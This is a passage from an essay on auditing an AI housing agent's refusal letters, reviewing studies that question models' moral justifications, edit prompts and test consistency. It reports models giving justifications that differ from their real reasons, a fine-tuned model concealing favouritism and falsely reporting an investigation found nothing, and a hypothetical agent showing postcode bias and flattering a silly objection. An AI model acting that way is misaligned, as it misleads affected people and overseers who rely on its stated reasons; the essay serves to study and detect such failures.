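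| A premise is false | Compare each factual claim with the records | Whether the records are right, and what the letter leaves out |
| The reason is insufficient | Put the obvious objections to it and score the replies | Whether the reason had anything to do with the decision |
| The reason did not operate | Change the fact that the letter names and run the system again | Whether something else mattered as well |
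| The system drops the reason in like cases | Change details that shouldn't matter and compare the decisions | Whether a standard that it applies to everyone is fair |
| It ignores the affected person's claim | Ask her for her objection and look for a reply to it | Whether the reply is adequate, and what other people would have said |

### Empty letters and false premises

Refusal letters that give no reason are the easiest failures to detect. An auditor can put Mira's name on a letter meant for someone with a complete file and no children. If the letter fits her case just as well, it gave no reason for refusing either of them.

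The auditor looks for a false premise by checking the letter against the records, as a critic in a debate would. But if the software dropped a page before it wrote the upload log, the letter and the log will agree and both will be wrong. This check also won't reveal a fact that the letter should have mentioned, such as the landlord's copy of the notice.

### Questions that an argument invites

No record can settle whether a missing page is a sufficient reason to refuse a family in a hard frost. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) proposes testing whether a model can defend its verdict against the objections that its own argument invites, which doesn't require knowing the correct verdict.

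The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues sorted everyday arguments into types and listed critical questions for testing each one. If the agent refuses Mira because the rules require every page, it is arguing from an established rule. A critic would ask whether the rule covers her case, whether another rule conflicts with it, and whether her circumstances justify an exception. If the agent argues that holding the flat would leave another family in a hostel, the critic would ask how likely that is.

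The test has four phases:

1. The model reads a moral dilemma and gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning it wrote before the verdict from the justification it presents to the reader.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main type of argument in each text. It then rewords the critical questions for that type to fit the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions, once for its reasoning and once for its justification.
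4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the answers.

The scoring uses three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier. The claims should be reasonable to believe, bear on the conclusion, and together give enough support for it. The judges decide whether each answer meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all, then score the defence as a whole in a similar way. A defence fails if it gets the lowest mark on any criterion. Under these criteria, a utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both pass while reaching opposite verdicts.

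Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models on 200 dilemmas that have no clearly preferable answer. Two judges were to score two texts from each model per dilemma, for a total of 7,200 "cells". They lost 400 because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning and another 22 because of refusals and technical errors, leaving 6,778.

| Model | Cells that failed | Average score, from 0 to 1 | Same type of argument in reasoning and justification |
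|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.89 | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.74 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 62.5% |

Most models defended their verdicts well. Their answers were almost always relevant and seldom contained an unreasonable claim. When a defense failed, it was usually because the answers gave too little support for the verdict. Only 2.1% of cells contained a contradiction or an abandoned argument.

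Every model whose reasoning the judges could score used a different form of argument in its justification than in its reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. The most common form in both texts was choosing an action because it serves some value, which accounted for about 72% of the reasoning and 67% of the justifications. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text for a reader.

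A change of form doesn't prove that a justification hides anything. The agent might reason that the office should protect children, then write that a refusal now spares another family's children a week in a hostel. The same concern could motivate both arguments. Also, only one judge classified the arguments, so some of the changes may come from the judge's inconsistency.

The models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than the justifications they showed to readers, by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is awkward for anyone who receives only the letter and not the reasoning. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the models could see both texts when defending their reasoning and only the justification when defending that.

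### What the scores can't settle

The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of pairs, and a person reviewed the other 352. Failures were rare, so chance alone would produce high agreement. Two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random, roughly the actual rate, would agree about 70% of the time. The judges disagreed most on Claude and Llama, at about 30% of pairs, and these were the cases where disagreement mattered most. Llama often ignored the required format, so the judges were partly scoring a technical fault.

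Favouritism doesn't explain the failure rates, even though both judges, Claude and GPT-5.4, were also contestants. GPT-5.4 came first, which looks suspicious, but Claude agreed with nearly all the passes and failures GPT-5.4 gave itself. Claude came last, and GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences for insufficiency about as often as Claude did. The two judges could still share a taste in arguments.

The judges saw only the developers' summaries of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning, which can misrepresent it, and they saw none of GPT-5.4's reasoning. If Mira's agent ran on one of these models, an outside auditor would face the same obstacle.

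Claude's results show the most serious limit. Its claims were among the most believable of any model's, yet it failed more often than any other. Its hedging probably explains both results, because a hedged claim is easier to believe but gives weaker support to a verdict. Across all the models, low-scoring defences used words such as "might" and "perhaps" about 50% more often than the rest, even though they were not longer.

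Hedging is sometimes evasion and sometimes a deserved concession. Suppose the agent, asked about the frost, grants that a day's delay might have been reasonable in such weather. Its score would fall, even though this is exactly the answer Mira has been hoping for. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a deserved concession from an evasive one, because nobody in the experiment had anything at stake, so there was no affected person to accept or reject a concession.

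### Performance and competence

A model might pass a test of justification by having read a great many arguments. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, raised this worry in *Nature* in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, describes their distinction between moral performance and moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, but it is competent only if it produces them based on morally relevant considerations.

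A clerk who copies every decision from a conscientious colleague performs as well as the colleague does, until the colleague is ill and a family arrives with a problem that neither clerk has seen before. Haas and colleagues therefore think evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a system will keep behaving well on a large scale.

One proposal is to make three changes to the way researchers test models. Models have already read the standard moral puzzles and commentary, so the tests need unfamiliar cases designed to catch a model that merely guesses what people want to hear. Researchers should also vary each case, changing some details that matter morally and others that don't. For example, lying to a spouse becomes acceptable when it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. Moral customs also differ between cultures, so a single set of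 tests may not suit everyone.

The questioning method only partly meets these demands. The strong form of the worry is that a model merely imitates moral reasoning and will collapse when someone challenges the steps of its argument. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that their results count against this, because their models didn't collapse. But the dilemmas came from a collection published in 2023, and whether a rule has exceptions is an old question, so a model could have learned to imitate the replies as well as the arguments.

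*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping the question of competence separate from the study of what models write about moral problems. This is sensible for an office choosing an agent, because the office can test whether the agent's decisions follow the relevant facts without first settling whether the agent understands them.

### Lofty reasons and coherent excuses

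A letter can also sound more principled than the decision it defends. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, 2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. In one, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. A judge model sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through obedience to rules, to abstract principles.

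About 86% of the models' answers fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. About half of people reason at the fourth stage, where law and social order matter most. Model size and prompt wording made little difference. For most models, the stated reasons and chosen actions broadly matched, but some gave high-minded reasons for actions that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. It was largest in medium-sized models such as Llama 4 Scout and smallest in large models trained to reason.

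Their explanation is "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to talk like mature moral thinkers without developing as people do. They present this as a hypothesis, since their data show only a correlation. They also recognise that their reasoning may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble the answers developers reward.

Another weakness in the evidence for decoupling is that Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can reach the same decision at any stage. Heinz might steal the drug because he believes in the value of life or because he fears what his in-laws will say, so it is hard to say what would make the theft itself a low-stage action. The finding about vocabulary is more useful, because if nearly every model appeals to dignity and universal rights in nearly every dilemma, Mira can learn almost nothing from those words about how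 the agent treated her.

In a simpler check without stages, an auditor could delete the decision from the agent's letter, show the reasons to several readers, and ask them what the office must have decided. If they expect Mira to get the flat, the reasons don't support the refusal. If they can't tell, the reasons are too vague to support any decision.

This check would miss a coherent excuse, a concern that Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) raise in *Follow the Norm*. They gave three small models extra training. One version of each model learned everyday rules about fairness and cheating, drawn largely from Reddit discussions, and another learned cynical, self-serving replacements written by a language model. The researchers then gave each model dilemmas, such as discovering that an unqualified person had got a job through favouritism, and made it choose whether to conceal or reveal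 what it had found.

Without the extra training, a LLaMA model mostly justified its choices with safety rules or moral principles. After learning the cynical rules, it gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time. In one case, it chose to report that an investigation had found nothing wrong, to keep matters confidential and protect the company's reputation. It also defended hiding things as setting "clear boundaries", a phrase usually found in safety advice.

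These justifications were coherent. In a larger automated test, 63.4% of this model's answers broke the relevant norm but were internally consistent. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such an answer is harder to contest than a confused one, because readers can tell from contradictions that something is wrong. A supervisor who checks letters only for coherence might prefer the cynical agent's.

The reasons also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. An instruction to value honesty and fairness made even the cynical LLaMA justify every choice by moral principles. An opposite instruction made the ordinary LLaMA give self-interested reasons 85% of the time. Each of these percentages comes from only 20 answers, and the other two models behaved somewhat differently. One of them, Qwen, still gave mostly moral reasons after the cynical training.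 Even so, an office should keep a copy of the agent's instructions with every letter, because a single added sentence may have changed how the letter sounds.

Judge models may be poor at noticing when a model's stated reasons don't fit its actions. The two judges in *Follow the Norm* agreed well on whether an answer was correct, but poorly on whether the rule a model stated fitted the action it chose (0.25, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). An office that wants to check whether its letters support its decisions should probably have people do it.

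Nguyen and colleagues propose treating a model's reasons as testimony, which a forum can question even if the model made them up after the decision. This works well for tracing a bad excuse back to the training data or instructions behind it. But testimony can be false, so the forum also needs a way to check whether the stated reason affected the decision.

### Changing the reason in the letter

The direct test is to change the fact given in the letter and see whether the decision changes. Researchers who plant hints in questions run this test on a cause they chose. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to causes that nobody planted.

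In one example, a model called Gemma misread code that produced random numbers from 2 to 11, usually describing the range as 2 to 9. An investigating agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma. If so, renaming them should remove the error. The agent changed the names to "a" and "b" without changing what the code did, and the mistake fell from 26 out of 30 answers to 1 out of 30.

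Karvonen and colleagues automated this procedure. A program collects many answers to the same prompt and flags surprising behaviour. An investigating agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects new answers after each edit, and writes an explanation. A judge model checks the explanation against the results. An investigation costs about two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study, so a housing office could afford one for every refusal.

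The results served as a test of three interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity while it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activity, another describes it in sentences, and the third breaks it into labelled features. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. If the tools reveal the causes of that behaviour, the predictor's estimates should be more accurate with them than without them.

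The tools didn't improve the predictions. The score was the chance that the predictor would rate an edit that mattered above one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. For Gemma, the predictor scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. Two other predictors also gained nothing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the descriptions in sentences.

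The tools usually picked up the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the descriptions for 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour and found a plain statement that one thing caused the other in only 3 cases. The descriptions could also mislead. In one case, a user asked what goals people set when they stream video games. Gemma looked up a channel the user had never mentioned, having copied its name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting was irrelevant.

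Such tools are still useful. They have helped researchers find strange habits that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, because those habits show up as ideas that seem out of place. A postcode wouldn't stand out in this way, because it belongs in Mira's file. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the tools from altering the network's activity, since this would have come close to running the experiment itself. Editing the file is the better method for an office that can rerun its agent. The tools might matter more for causes that no one can cleanly edit, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested.

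Asking an agent what influenced its answer is no substitute for editing the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. The researchers showed two Qwen models their own answers to moral questions in which the user had first stated an opinion, and asked whether each answer would change without that opinion. The smaller model always said yes and the larger one always said no, regardless of whether the answer actually changed. Training on the results of edits improved their predictions, but a different model with the same training predicted the changes just as well, so there was no sign that the models had special knowledge of themselves.

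The edit test has blind spots too. If Mira's proof of income is also out of date, the agent might refuse her with or without the page. The page would then appear to make no difference, although it would have been enough on its own to cause a refusal. Small effects are easy to miss. Karvonen and colleagues counted a change of 15 percentage points or less as no effect. That threshold is reasonable for studying odd behaviour, but not for deciding who gets a home. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 50% to 60%, the office would need nearly 400 runs of each version of the file.

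### Like cases and relevant differences

A reason can affect the decision in Mira's case but not in her neighbour's. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), by the same three researchers as the questioning method, tests for this with nine models and three simulated dilemmas in which an agent has to act. Among other things, it requires that a model's verdict stay the same when punctuation, wording or the names of tools change. Models that defended their verdicts well under questioning failed requirements of this kind, so a model that can defend a decision evidently won't always make it consistently.

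The rate of violations depends on the settings as well as the model. Adjusting only the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, changed the rate by as much as 48 percentage points. An auditor therefore has to test the agent exactly as the office runs it.

Models may notice what matters more consistently than they act on it. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models picked out much the same features of scenarios with and without added morally irrelevant material. So an agent may mention Mira's children in every version of her file and still decide differently when someone changes the font.

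Testing for invariance isn't enough, since an agent that refuses everybody would pass. The auditor also has to make changes that ought to matter, such as replacing the frost with a warm July or adding a third child, and see whether the agent responds. Somebody must first decide which changes ought to matter. Most people would agree that the frost should matter and the font shouldn't, but they might argue about whether three earlier reminders about the page should count.

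### Objections from outside the argument

In the questioning method, the type of argument determines the questions. Henselmans and colleagues found no type that was much easier to defend than the others, so a model couldn't gain much by choosing a convenient one. But nobody using this method would ask whether the landlord had a copy of the notice, because that question depends on Mira's circumstances rather than the type of argument.

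*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar gap in most tests of moral competence. The scenarios are tidy, with the moral features already highlighted, and the tests rarely check whether a model can recognise that it needs more information, which a good official would have telephoned someone to get before refusing Mira.

Henselmans and colleagues call for tests that include the people a decision affects, so that a deserved concession can count in a system's favour and a merely flattering one against it. Mira's satisfaction can't show which kind she received, because she wants the flat and would welcome either. One way to tell them apart is to give the agent two objections on her behalf, one serious and one silly. The system should give way only to the serious one, since giving way to both would be flattery and giving way to neither would mean ignoring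 a good objection.

### Six tests on one refusal

Suppose the letter tells Mira that her eviction notice was missing its last page, that the office had asked her for that page, and that the office could not judge how urgent her case was without the date. An auditor applies the tests in order and gets these results, which are invented.

The letter gives a reason. It wouldn't fit an applicant with a complete file, so it passes.

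Its premises match the records. Only four of the five pages reached the office, and the message log contains a request for the fifth. The log can't show that the request went to an old email address and that Mira never saw it.

The agent then defends the refusal by saying that the rule covers her case, that no other rule overrides it, and that other families on the list also have children and face the frost. Both judges pass this defence. On a second attempt, the agent concedes that a short delay might have been justified, and one judge fails it for not supporting its verdict enough. The auditor has learned that the agent can argue, but she would be wrong to prefer the first, firmer defence.

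Next, she runs the agent 400 times on each of four versions of Mira's file:

| Refusals | Last page missing | Last page supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **Mira's postcode** | 96% | 20% |
| **A postcode across the river** | 35% | 19% |

Supplying the page cuts refusals from 96% to 20%, so the reason given in the letter did affect the decision. If the auditor had stopped there, she would have reported that the letter was honest.

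Changing the postcode exposes the failure. When the page is missing, the agent refuses 96% of the time in Mira's district but only 35% across the river. With a complete file, the postcode makes no detectable difference. The agent did refuse Mira because of the missing page, but it usually wouldn't have refused someone with a better address for the same reason.

The auditor found the postcode problem because she thought to vary postcodes. The agent also ranks people lower if they send their documents from a phone, but nobody knows this because nobody varied that detail. The supplier corrects the postcode problem by making the agent equally strict in every district. It now refuses 96% of applicants with a missing page wherever they live, and passes the test of whether it treats like cases alike more convincingly than a lenient agent with a small bias would.

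Finally, the auditor asks Mira what she would say to the office. Mira replies that no request reached her and that her landlord could have confirmed the date in a two-minute call. Neither the letter nor the agent's defence addresses this. The auditor passes the reply to the agent, which moves Mira up the list. The auditor then tries the silly objection, that Mira's cousin once met the mayor, and the agent moves Mira up for that too.

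The office refused another applicant in the same week. He has moved in with his sister and no longer reads the office's messages, so nobody will ever hear his objection, and his file passes the other five tests.
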